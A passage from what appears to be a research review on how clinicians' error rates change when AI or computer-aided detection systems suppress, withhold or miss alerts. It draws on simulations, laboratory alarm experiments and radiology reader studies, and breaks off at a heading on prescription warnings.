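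The team scored the results mainly by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the bad outcome gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

| Task and hospital | Clinicians alone | AI alone | All predictions shown | Some suppressed (range of three auditors) |
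|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Suppression helped at discharge, where the clinicians were better than the AI and showing every prediction made them much worse. At triage the AI was better, and suppression removed at least half of the benefit of showing its predictions. In three of the four rows, suppression brought the result close to that of clinicians alone. This follows partly from the simulation's assumption that hiding a prediction restores the clinician's original decision.

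The rules also let a prediction turn a clinician's "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse, so showing it can only remove misses and add false alarms. Hiding it can only undo that change, so the simulated clinicians could never miss more sick patients under suppression than they did without AI. Brown and colleagues had a reason for this one-way rule, since earlier research suggests that clinicians are reluctant to dismiss a warning about a severe outcome. But the rule leaves out the possibility that seeing no prediction may reassure clinicians.

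Brown and colleagues found that their results largely did not depend on the 20% acceptance rate. They did not vary what clinicians do when a prediction is hidden, and they acknowledge leaving out how users interpret the absence of an alert. They propose a three-group trial in which clinicians see all, some or none of the recommendations. A trial would also avoid a problem with using records, where a good decision to rate a patient as urgent looks like a false alarm if prompt treatment prevents the bad outcome.

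### Which patients the AI leaves to the clinician

A withholding rule usually relies on the AI's confidence, so it doesn't withhold predictions that are confidently wrong. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, looked for such errors in models that predict 25 conditions from intensive care records and chest X-rays. They measured calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For their main model, MedFuse, this gap was about 2 percentage points across all patients, but it averaged 49 points among patients who had the condition being predicted and 9 among those who did not.

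Part of that contrast is arithmetic. Suppose that 6% of patients have a disease and a model gives everyone a 6% risk. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 94% confident that each sick patient is well, and it is wrong every time. The gap is 94 points for the sick and 6 for the well. MedFuse's gaps for one category, "other upper respiratory disease", were very similar, at 92 and 5.5. Large gaps among the sick therefore do not prove that a model's probabilities are wrong.

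They still matter for selective prediction, because a rule based on confidence treats a 6% risk as a safe negative. Imagine 1,000 patients, 60 of whom have a rare condition, and a system that withholds any risk estimate between 20% and 80%. With invented but plausible numbers, it could sort them like this:

| AI's internal result | Sick | Well | Share who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident positive | 5 | 1 | 83% |
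| Withheld | 18 | 54 | 25% |
| Confident negative | 37 | 885 | 4% |

Disease is four times as common in the withheld group as among patients overall, so a clinician who gets a notice should be more suspicious. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration in chest X-rays, where standard methods deferred cases of a rare condition disproportionately often. But most of the sick patients in the example are among the confident negatives. If the AI decides those cases alone, it misses all 37. If it only advises, their diagnosis depends on whether clinicians overrule it.

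Lechuga López and colleagues found that withholding uncertain outputs, which should make the remaining ones more reliable, often made them less so. MedFuse had an AUROC of 0.739 when it withheld nothing and 0.705 on average across a range of withholding thresholds. The decline was generally worse for conditions with larger gaps among patients who had them. Training the model to give more weight to rare conditions raised this average to 0.764, although the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant. These results come from a single intensive care dataset and involve no clinicians. They concern the cases for which a selective system shows its output, and a simulation that starts from a poor selection of cases will give a poor estimate even if clinicians behave exactly as it assumes.

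### How much a change in behavior could matter

Data from the Dutch breast screening program are detailed enough to test how much a simulation's results depend on what it assumes about clinicians. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues of 41,469 mammography exams from 2003 to 2018. Their AI estimated the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. When it was certain, it decided alone whether to recall the woman for more tests. When it was uncertain, the researchers used the original decision of the two radiologists who had read the exam. They set the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

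The AI decided 38% of the exams alone. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 for standard double reading, and the cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7. On this evidence, the program could cut radiologists' reading by more than a third while missing almost no additional cancers.

Cancer was slightly less common in the deferred exams than in the others (8.6 versus 9.8 per 1,000), a difference small enough to be due to chance. Radiologists would therefore learn almost nothing about the risk of cancer from a deferral. By the formula given earlier, a radiologist with a d′ of 1.5 should move the cutoff by less than 0.05. But the deferred exams were harder. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that, according to Verboom, radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was unsure about.

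The simulation includes those extra mistakes because it uses the radiologists' real decisions. But the radiologists made those decisions while reading every exam in the program, including the easy ones. Under the hybrid strategy, they would see only the exams that the AI could not settle, and they would know it. That could make them more careful, or it could tire them and change how much evidence they require.

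The following check is illustrative. Deferred exams made up 61.9% of the total and contained 8.6 cancers per 1,000, so every 1,000 exams in the program included about 5.3 deferred cancers (0.619 × 8.6). If the radiologists' miss rate on those rose by 5 or 10 percentage points, the program would lose this many more:

| Rise in miss rate on deferred exams | Additional cancers missed per 1,000 exams | Detection rate per 1,000 exams |
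|---|---|---|
| None (the simulation) | 0 | 6.6 |
| 5 points | 0.27 | 6.3 |
| 10 points | 0.53 | 6.1 |

The calculation assumes that the AI's own decisions stay the same, that the rise applies equally to all deferred cancers, and that radiologists do not make up for it elsewhere, for example by reading better with a lighter workload. The miss rate is for the two radiologists together, so if one often caught what the other overlooked, each would probably have to get worse by more than 5 points to produce the first loss. The 5 and 10 points are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a rise in this program.

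Even so, the reported difference in detection between the two strategies was only 0.1 per 1,000. A rise of about 2 points in the miss rate would add another 0.1 per 1,000, and a rise of 5 points would add more than 0.2. The conclusion that detection would hardly change therefore depends heavily on radiologists reading deferred exams just as they did before.

A prospective study could test this, but it would have to be very large. The team plans one involving 84,000 women, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If half of them had standard reading and half had hybrid reading, radiologists would find roughly 280 cancers in each group. They would find about 11 fewer if misses rose by 5 points and about 22 fewer if misses rose by 10, but chance alone would often make two groups of that size differ by 20 or more. A more sensitive test would compare how radiologists read the same deferred exams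 when they know that the AI abstained and when they don't.

Results from actual use can also differ from "no change" in the other direction. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study in which radiologists read only the mammograms that an AI had not classified as low risk, about a third of the total. Cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by almost as much. The AI selected exams by risk instead of uncertainty, so radiologists had good reason to be more suspicious of the exams they received. The increase could also have come from the AI's help in finding cancers, and the overall rates are not enough to separate that effect from a change in the radiologists' cutoffs.

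## Laboratory experiments on alarms, automated aids and rare targets

Laboratory experiments can test whether people change their criterion when an alert is missing, which a simulation that copies unaided decisions cannot do. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades. Volunteers watch gauges, sort images or search for hidden objects with help from an imperfect alarm. The researchers know the right answer on every trial, so they can measure how people's errors change when the alarm sounds and when it doesn't. Most of the volunteers are students, and their tasks are much simpler than a diagnosis.

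### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no action while the alarm is silent.

Researchers measure compliance by recording how often and how quickly people act on an alarm. Reliance on the alarm's silence is harder to measure because it consists of doing nothing. One method is to count how often people notice events that the alarm missed. Another is to give people a second task while they monitor a gauge. Those who rely on the silence can concentrate on the second task, so they do better on it than those who keep checking the gauge.

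An ideal user's compliance depends only on the share of alarms that are correct, and their reliance only on the share of silences that are correct. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, and missed events should reduce reliance. In the 1,000-patient hospital described earlier, suppressing alerts for the uncertain cases cuts alerts from 265 to 105 and raises the share that are correct from 32% to 57%. It also lowers the share of correct silences from 98.0% to 95.5%, so an ideal doctor would comply more and rely less.

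Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two responses are separate. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching for a gauge to leave its permitted range. Checking the gauge took some mental arithmetic. After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed on half of them. A quarter of the students had no aid, and another quarter had a perfect one. The rest had one of two aids that were right on only 60% of trials. One caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

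| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Failures reported after a true alarm | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Seconds to respond to those failures | 0.91 (no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

Students whose aid missed some failures behaved much as the theory predicts. They responded to its alarms at once, because the alarms were always right, and watched the gauge themselves the rest of the time. They caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, but they also reported a failure on 18% of the trials where it was correctly silent.

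Students responded less rationally to the other unreliable aid, which gave false alarms but never missed a failure. They could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded, but their average tracking error before any alarm or failure was 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures and roughly 100 to 130 for those with a perfect aid or none. The gap between the two unreliable aids could be due to chance. But the students who received false alarms tracked significantly worse than those with a perfect aid, even on trials where nothing failed and no alarm sounded. False alarms had reduced reliance on the aid as well as compliance with it.

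Dixon and colleagues suggest that this happens because false alarms are easier to notice than events the system misses. People who keep noticing errors may stop trusting the whole system, even when it is silent. The experiment had about eight students per group, too few to settle whether compliance and reliance are separate processes or two effects of one general level of trust.

This finding suggests a risk in suppressing alerts silently. If false alarms reduce trust in silence, removing them should restore it. Doctors would notice far fewer false alerts but might never hear about the extra patients the software failed to flag, so they could come to rely on silence more just as it became less reliable. The students who caught 95% of the missed failures had protections that these doctors would lack. They knew that silence was often wrong, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial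 to show whether they had been right.

### The cry-wolf effect

People respond less to alarms after repeated false ones. Breznitz named this the cry-wolf effect in 1984. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk write in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that people tend to respond slowly or ignore some alarms when fewer than half of a system's alarms are correct. The slow responses in the table above are a mild case of this effect. Students who had received many false alarms still reported 93% of the failures that came with a true alarm, but they took four times as long as students with a perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first.

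The cry-wolf effect is the main behavioral argument for suppressing poor alerts, and hospital staff complain of a similar problem. People should respond more strongly to each alert if alerts are fewer and better. Wiczorek and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Merkel and Wiczorek in which a stricter alarm threshold increased compliance without changing the total number of misses.

The total number of misses can stay the same while the patients who are missed change. Some misses happen because people ignore a true alarm, and others because there was no alarm. A stricter threshold with better compliance reduces misses from ignored alarms, so if the total is unchanged, misses without an alarm must have increased. A hospital that tracked only its overall miss rate would not notice that more of the patients it missed had never triggered an alert.

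### How far people move the criterion

Bartlett and McCarley tested how closely people follow the ideal version of the contingent criterion model, which uses separate cutoffs after a "yes" and a "no". In three experiments, 113 volunteers judged whether an image made of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue. An aid, which the volunteers knew was correct 93% of the time, answered first.

The aid helped, but not as much as it could have. The volunteers' hit rate rose from about 82% to 90%, and their d′ rose by 0.54. Ideal cutoffs would have added another 0.69 to d′. Even simply letting the better of the two, person or aid, make every decision would have added 0.29, which for most volunteers would have meant copying the aid.

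The volunteers moved their cutoffs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Their average c was −0.54 after a "yes", against an ideal of −1.19, and 0.60 after a "no", against an ideal of 1.19. Researchers call this "sluggish beta", after the likelihood ratio that sets the ideal cutoff. It also appears in other detection tasks when experimenters change how common a signal is or the penalty for each error. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the inefficient use of an aid in a task closer to real work. Adjusting too little loses much of the benefit of a good aid, but it also limits the harm when the aid gives no alert.

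A looser version of the coin-flip model, in which each person defers to the aid at their own fixed rate regardless of confidence, fits the data equally well, but only if those rates range evenly from almost never to almost always. Bartlett and McCarley think such complete inconsistency between people is unlikely, so they favor the criterion model. Doctors who raise their cutoff when there is no alert will mostly miss patients with mild or ambiguous signs, whereas doctors who simply defer to the aid will also miss some obvious cases.

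More detailed output did not solve the problem. In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, but the volunteers gained no more from it than from an aid that showed only the color. They seem to have ignored the number. Bartlett and McCarley, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, also found that changing how the aid displayed its output did not change how much people depended on it. Adding a confidence score to a notice of abstention may therefore achieve little unless clinicians also learn how to use it.

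In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time, and only the 85% and 96% aids improved discrimination. If an AI is right only about 60% of the time on its uncertain cases, clinicians may lose little useful information when those outputs are withheld. This result doesn't show how clinicians will interpret the missing outputs.

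### Alarms with an uncertain state

Most alarm systems have two states, alarm and no alarm. A likelihood alarm system adds one or more states in between, such as an amber light for a possible problem. This is the closest alarm research comes to announced abstention, because an intermediate state indicates uncertainty to the user instead of classifying the case as a "yes" or a "no".

Wiczorek and colleagues compared three such designs in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students decided which containers to repair while also doing arithmetic to order supplies. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. All three systems detected faults equally well and flagged the same 68 containers, but divided them differently. The students had a long practice session with feedback, and the researchers then told them how often each message was correct. The students could not inspect the containers themselves.

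| System | Message | Containers flagged | Share faulty | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | "Too high" | 68 | 43% | 56% |
| Three states | "Too high" | 16 | 88% | 100% |
| | "Potentially too high" | 52 | 29% | 23% |
| Four states | "Too high" | 16 | 88% | 100% |
| | "Probably too high" | 18 | 50% | 67% |
| | "Potentially too high" | 34 | 18% | 3% |

The students closely matched their responses to the meaning of each message. They repaired every container that had a strong alarm and almost none that had the weakest warning. As a result, they made fewer wrong decisions with three states than with two, and fewer still with four.

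The improvement came entirely from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of misses did not differ significantly between the systems, and the table shows why. In the three-state system, about 15 of the 52 containers with a warning were faulty. The students repaired only 12 of the 52 and could not tell which were faulty, so they probably left about three-quarters of the faulty ones unrepaired. With the uncertain message, the cry-wolf effect occurred for warnings instead of alarms.

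Under the experiment's rules, this was sensible. Students lost two points for either a miss or an unnecessary repair, so they should have repaired a container only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. Only 43% of the two-state system's alarms were correct, so the students using it should have ignored them completely. But errors have different consequences in medicine. In the hospital example, doctors should treat at any probability above 10%, so even the weakest warning, at 18%, would be a reason to act. Doctors who took such a message as an all-clear would miss patients they should have treated.

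In an earlier experiment with the same task, Wiczorek and Manzey let some participants open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. Participants without this option responded to 99% of the strong alarms and 31% of the warnings. Those who had it checked 92% of the warnings. An uncertain message can therefore prompt people to look more closely, at least when checking is quick and gives a definite answer, but a doctor's next step might be a scan that takes hours and gives an ambiguous result.

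These experiments probably show announced abstention at its best, because the students knew how often each message was correct and the wording, "potentially too high", suggested a fault. A clinician who reads "the model defers to you" isn't told how often that message is correct or which answer is more likely.

### Rare targets

Missing alerts also make disease seem rarer, because when an AI flags most of the sick patients, fewer cases remain among the patients without an alert. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search images for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the miss rates were 7%, 16% and 30%, respectively.

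Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that prevalence changes two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling an item a target, which corresponds to the criterion c, and how long the person searches before answering "absent". Both changes cause misses. A radiologist who requires strong evidence sees the shadow on the scan and dismisses it, while one who gives up early may never look at it. Researchers still dispute how much early quitting contributes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation for the effect in searches where the display moves.

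The best overall evidence is a meta-analysis in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). It combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of the same kind of search at low (1–30%) and medium (40–60%) prevalence. At low prevalence, people's criterion was on average 1.80 standard deviations stricter (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in d′ was only 0.13 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. People who search for rare targets thus demand more evidence but, on average, remain about as good at telling targets from other items. Professional radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ detectably from novices.

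The true average shift is probably somewhat smaller than 1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers mainly publish striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Their main new finding was that the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms a correct "absent", which teaches people to expect no target. Without feedback, the effect reverses in some tasks where people classify items one at a time, and people label more borderline items as targets when targets become rare.

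Clinicians seldom get such immediate feedback, so the shift seen in the laboratory may overstate what happens at work. But the feedback they do get is also selective. A doctor who treats a patient without pneumonia may see the negative test result the next day, while a patient sent home with undiagnosed pneumonia may go to another hospital, and the first doctor may not learn of the missed diagnosis.

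Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect in a real clinic. Over nine months, they inserted 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

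The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six readers in the laboratory found 7 of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

Calculated from those rates, the criterion c rose from −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, but d′ also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. The drop in d′ may not be real. Only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, so the false-alarm rate there is based on ten errors in 50 readings. With five or six errors, d′ would have been almost the same as in the laboratory.

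The criterion shift was also much smaller than the ideal. When prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, a reader with a d′ of 1.5 should raise c by about 3 if the consequences of errors stay the same, but these radiologists raised it by 0.44. The consequences did differ, because no patient depended on the laboratory readings. Evans and colleagues could not run both conditions in the same setting, so some of the difference may come from the setting rather than prevalence. They doubt that motivation explains the difference, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

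The effect can be corrected. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which briefly showing people frequent targets, with feedback, made them more willing to report targets for some time afterward. In a simulated mammography task, feedback that exaggerated people's misses reversed the effect.

The absence of an alert should produce a much smaller shift than these experiments did. The studies in the meta-analysis compared prevalences that were 25 to 48 percentage points apart, and larger gaps produced larger shifts. In the 1,000-patient hospital, the absence of an alert lowers the probability of disease by only 5.5 percentage points, from 10% to 4.5%.

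### Predictions for each form of withholding

The earlier predictions assumed that doctors move their criterion exactly as far as they should. The experiments suggest that half that distance is more realistic. The table below shows the error rates for the same invented hospital, recalculated for this smaller shift.

| Situation | Miss rate, ideal shift | Miss rate, half shift | False-alarm rate, half shift |
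|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Silent suppression, doctors know the 4.5% risk | 43% | 32% | 15% |
| Silent suppression, doctors still assume a 2% risk | 64% | 42% | 10% |
| Announced abstention, doctors know the 15.6% risk | 14% | 18% | 28% |
| Announced abstention, doctors assume a 4.5% risk | 43% | 32% | 15% |

The shifts are in the same directions as before but smaller. The experiments also suggest that, under silent suppression, clinicians' d′ should stay about the same and clinicians should respond more readily to the remaining alerts.

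Clinicians may miss more diagnoses over time in patients without an alert, as they see fewer false alerts and come to trust the absence of an alert more. Clinicians who know that the software often fails to flag sick patients should do better, as the students with the miss-prone aid did, but the extra checking will take time from other work.

When an AI announces that it is abstaining, whether clinicians become more or less likely to report disease still depends on what they believe the notice means. The likelihood-alarm experiments suggest that people can follow an alert's correct meaning closely once they have learned it, but these experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to an unexplained notice. The prevalence research suggests that people who expect more disease among deferred cases will report it more readily, although one experiment with AI that defers found the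 reverse.

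## Reader and prescribing studies in which the system misses a true case

The volunteers who judged dots and containers had no medical training and were not responsible for patients. Researchers have run similar tests with radiologists and medical students, using software that sometimes fails to flag a real problem. The software did not withhold alerts on purpose, but a missed case looks the same on the screen as a suppressed alert, so these studies suggest how silent suppression could affect sick patients.

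### Cancers without a prompt

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the UK's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial AI product. Lunit prompted them to look at any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers chose cases on which Lunit was often wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and gave false prompts on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

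On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found 10 of these cancers alone but only 5 or 6 with the AI.

On the 14 normal mammograms with false prompts, the readers' median false-alarm rate fell from 79% without AI to 61% with it, although a prompt should make a reader more suspicious. Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, see this as a sign that readers reviewed false prompts more quickly and superficially. The readers may also have taken low scores on the prompts to mean that the regions were probably harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram with prompts scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, and only two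 did with AI.

A third possible explanation is the order of the sessions. Every reader used the AI in the second round, so anything that made readers less willing to recall patients between rounds would have both raised misses and lowered false alarms. For the 28 cases that the AI got wrong, c rose from −0.68 to 0, while d′ went from −0.2 to −0.5. The negative d′ means that readers recalled the normal cases more often than the cancers. This can happen because the researchers selected these cases by the AI's errors, and a normal mammogram that the AI misreads may look suspicious to people too.

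These values of d′ and c combine results from cancers without prompts and normal scans with prompts. To tell whether readers apply a stricter cutoff or discriminate less well when there is no prompt, researchers would also need the false-alarm rate on normal scans without prompts. The test set contained only six such scans, and the abstract gives no result for them.

Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues conclude that readers missed some tumors because they searched less. But the 6% drop in the fixation rate is small compared with the fall in detection, and the rate doesn't show whether readers looked at the tumor. Some may have seen it and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it. Fixations were also 0.02 seconds shorter with the AI.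 AuntMinnie reports this for the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract reports it for normal mammograms with false prompts.

In this test set, a negative AI result should not have reassured anyone. The AI gave negative results for 35% of the cancers and 30% of the normal mammograms, so L, the ratio that determines the ideal change in the cutoff, was 1.17. A reader who knew this would have become slightly more suspicious after a negative result. The readers had no way to know it, and they may have expected the AI to flag most cancers, as a good AI does in ordinary screening. Hall quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that radiologists used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

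Looking less at tissue the AI hasn't marked is often efficient. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, while spending more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Spending less time there becomes dangerous when the AI misses a tumor in that tissue.

### A false "normal"

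Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested how radiologists respond when an AI explicitly gives a wrong answer. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the others, the radiologists believed they were evaluating new AI programs, but one of the researchers had made up the results. Each image was marked "Normal" or "Abnormal", and the experimenter also read the result aloud. The result was a false "normal" for four patients with cancer and a false "abnormal" for eight without it. One radiologist recognized the deception, so the analysis covers five.

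The radiologists were told that the AI's results would be kept in the patient's file in two of the AI sessions and deleted in the other. In one of the "kept" sessions, images labelled abnormal also had a box around the suspicious area.

| Condition | Misses after a false "normal" | False alarms after a false "abnormal" | Change in cutoff after "normal" | Change in cutoff after "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
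| No AI (same X-rays) | 2.7% | 51.4% | – | – |
| Results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% | +1.49 | −1.05 |
| Results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% | +1.31 | −0.82 |
| Results kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% | +1.11 | −0.82 |

The last two columns, calculated from the error rates, show how far the radiologists must have moved their cutoffs if they could still tell patients apart as well as before. Combining the two groups of X-rays is misleading because it makes the radiologists appear to have lost their skill. When results were kept, the combined d′ falls from 1.9 to −0.6 while c changes only from −0.98 to −0.76. In the contingent criterion model, a "normal" result raises the cutoff and an "abnormal" result lowers it, which explains the same errors without any loss of skill.

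The shifts were also close to ideal. "Normal" appeared on 4 of the 45 X-rays with cancer and 37 of the 45 without. A radiologist with a d′ of 1.5 who knew those rates should have raised the cutoff by 1.48 after a "normal" and lowered it by 1.09 after an "abnormal". The radiologists in the "kept" session raised theirs by 1.49 and lowered it by 1.05. They didn't know the exact rates, but they had been told, correctly, that each program had an AUROC above 0.85.

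The match is so close that it must be partly luck. The miss rates come from four X-rays and five radiologists, or 20 readings per session, and the 95% confidence interval for misses without AI runs from 0.4% to 16%. If the true rate was 16%, a "normal" result from the sham AI moved the cutoff by only about 0.55. Still, the calculation is a reason not to treat every extra miss as a lapse, because radiologists who sensibly trust a mostly correct aid will repeat some of its errors. The radiologists in this study were more accurate with the sham AI than without it on the X-rays it got right.

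Deleting the results reduced false alarms slightly, from 86.0% to 80.5%, but the reduction in misses could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to disagree with an AI when there will be a record of it. The effect could be larger in a hospital, since nobody in the experiment risked a lawsuit.

Radiologists' misses fell from 33.0% to 20.7% with the boxes, even though the cancers the system missed had no boxes. Boxes on other images may have saved radiologists effort, leaving them more energy to search the images labelled normal. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may also have helped.

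### Computer-aided detection

Long before current AI, mammography readers used computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks areas of an image that may contain cancer. The marks are supposed to direct readers' attention and leave the interpretation to them. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, however, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found signs that readers also drew conclusions from the absence of marks.

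Alberdi and colleagues followed up a British trial in which 50 practitioners read 180 cases with and without the program R2 ImageChecker. On average, the program made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. But only about 16 of the cases were cancers that the program had missed, too few to study how readers responded to those errors, so Alberdi and colleagues put together 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The program had missed 20 of these cancers, either by leaving the mammogram unmarked or by marking only the wrong areas.

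Twenty readers from the trial saw the cases with the program's output and found only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without the output. Those readers found 68% of the cancers.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CAD | 68% | 86% | 1.55 | 0.31 |
| With CAD | 52% | 90% | 1.33 | 0.62 |

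Based on these averages, most of the difference seems to come from a stricter cutoff (c). If only c had changed, misses would have risen from 32% to 44%, but they actually rose to 48%. The small difference in d′ may come from averaging over readers with different cutoffs.

The effect was strongest for cancers on mammograms with no marks. Readers recalled 33% of these cancers with CAD and 54% without it, excluding six that were probably invisible on a mammogram. Experienced readers helped identify those six by re-examining the images knowing where each tumor was. For cancers on mammograms where CAD had marked only the wrong areas, readers recalled 55% with CAD and 67% without it. Readers using CAD also recalled significantly fewer of the unmarked normal mammograms. More misses and fewer false alarms on unmarked images are what the theory predicts if readers take a missing mark as evidence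 against cancer.

Alberdi and colleagues consider two ways a missing mark could lead readers to overlook a true case. Readers may search an unmarked image less carefully, or they may notice something ambiguous and dismiss it because the software has not marked it. They add that it can be rational to treat the lack of marks as evidence that the image is normal. The program placed about two marks on the average case, so an unmarked image was unusual and could be more informative than a marked one.

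The inference was wrong for these cases, and the readers had no warning. All 20 had used the program in the trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers, but in these cases it missed two-thirds. Of the ten readers who completed a questionnaire afterward, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the trial. The readers were in a similar position to the doctors in the invented hospital that starts suppressing alerts without telling anyone.

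The main weakness is that different people read the cases with and without CAD, and the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without. The group without CAD also did slightly better on the cancers the program had marked correctly, which could be chance or could mean that they were better or less strict readers.

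Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, had more control over the images but tested volunteers they had trained, not radiologists. The volunteers looked for cancerous masses that the researchers had pasted into normal mammograms. In some experiments, a red box imitated a CAD mark, and the volunteers knew that it would usually, but not always, contain the mass. The table compares unmarked images in those experiments with similar images in experiments without CAD. Its d′ and c values are calculated from average error rates.

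| Search task | CAD in use? | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known cancer, rare | No | 10.2% | 0.2% | 4.15 | 0.80 |
| | Yes, image unmarked | 25.8% | 2.0% | 2.70 | 0.70 |
| Varied masses, rare | No | 20.0% | 13.1% | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| | Yes, image unmarked | 16.3% | 32.2% | 1.44 | −0.26 |
| Varied masses, common | No | 8.5% | 10.8% | 2.61 | −0.07 |
| | Yes, image unmarked (Experiment 4) | 13.5% | 27.4% | 1.70 | −0.25 |
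| | Yes, image unmarked (Experiment 5) | 14.6% | 6.9% | 2.54 | 0.21 |

Volunteers with CAD who looked for one known cancer that appeared in 2% of images missed two and a half times as many unmarked cancers as volunteers without CAD. An unmarked image had a cancer risk of about 0.5% instead of 2%, which would justify raising the cutoff c by about 0.3 and missing about 17% of the cancers. The volunteers with CAD missed 26%, and their false alarms also rose, whereas a stricter cutoff would have lowered them. A stricter cutoff therefore does not explain the result. These volunteers may have searched less carefully or become tired, since they judged 5,000 images with rare cancers and those without CAD judged 1,000.

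The other comparisons gave mixed results. When masses were varied and rare, volunteers with CAD missed no more unmarked cancers than the group without it, but they gave many more false alarms. In Experiment 5, the groups differed almost entirely in their cutoff for reporting a mass. The groups with and without CAD were always made up of different people, whose willingness to report a mass varied widely, so the differences in c and d′ are uncertain. Kunar and colleagues provide good evidence that an unmarked cancer is easier to miss than a correctly marked one, but weaker evidence that it is easier to miss than a cancer in a clinic without CAD.

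### Failures to warn about a prescription

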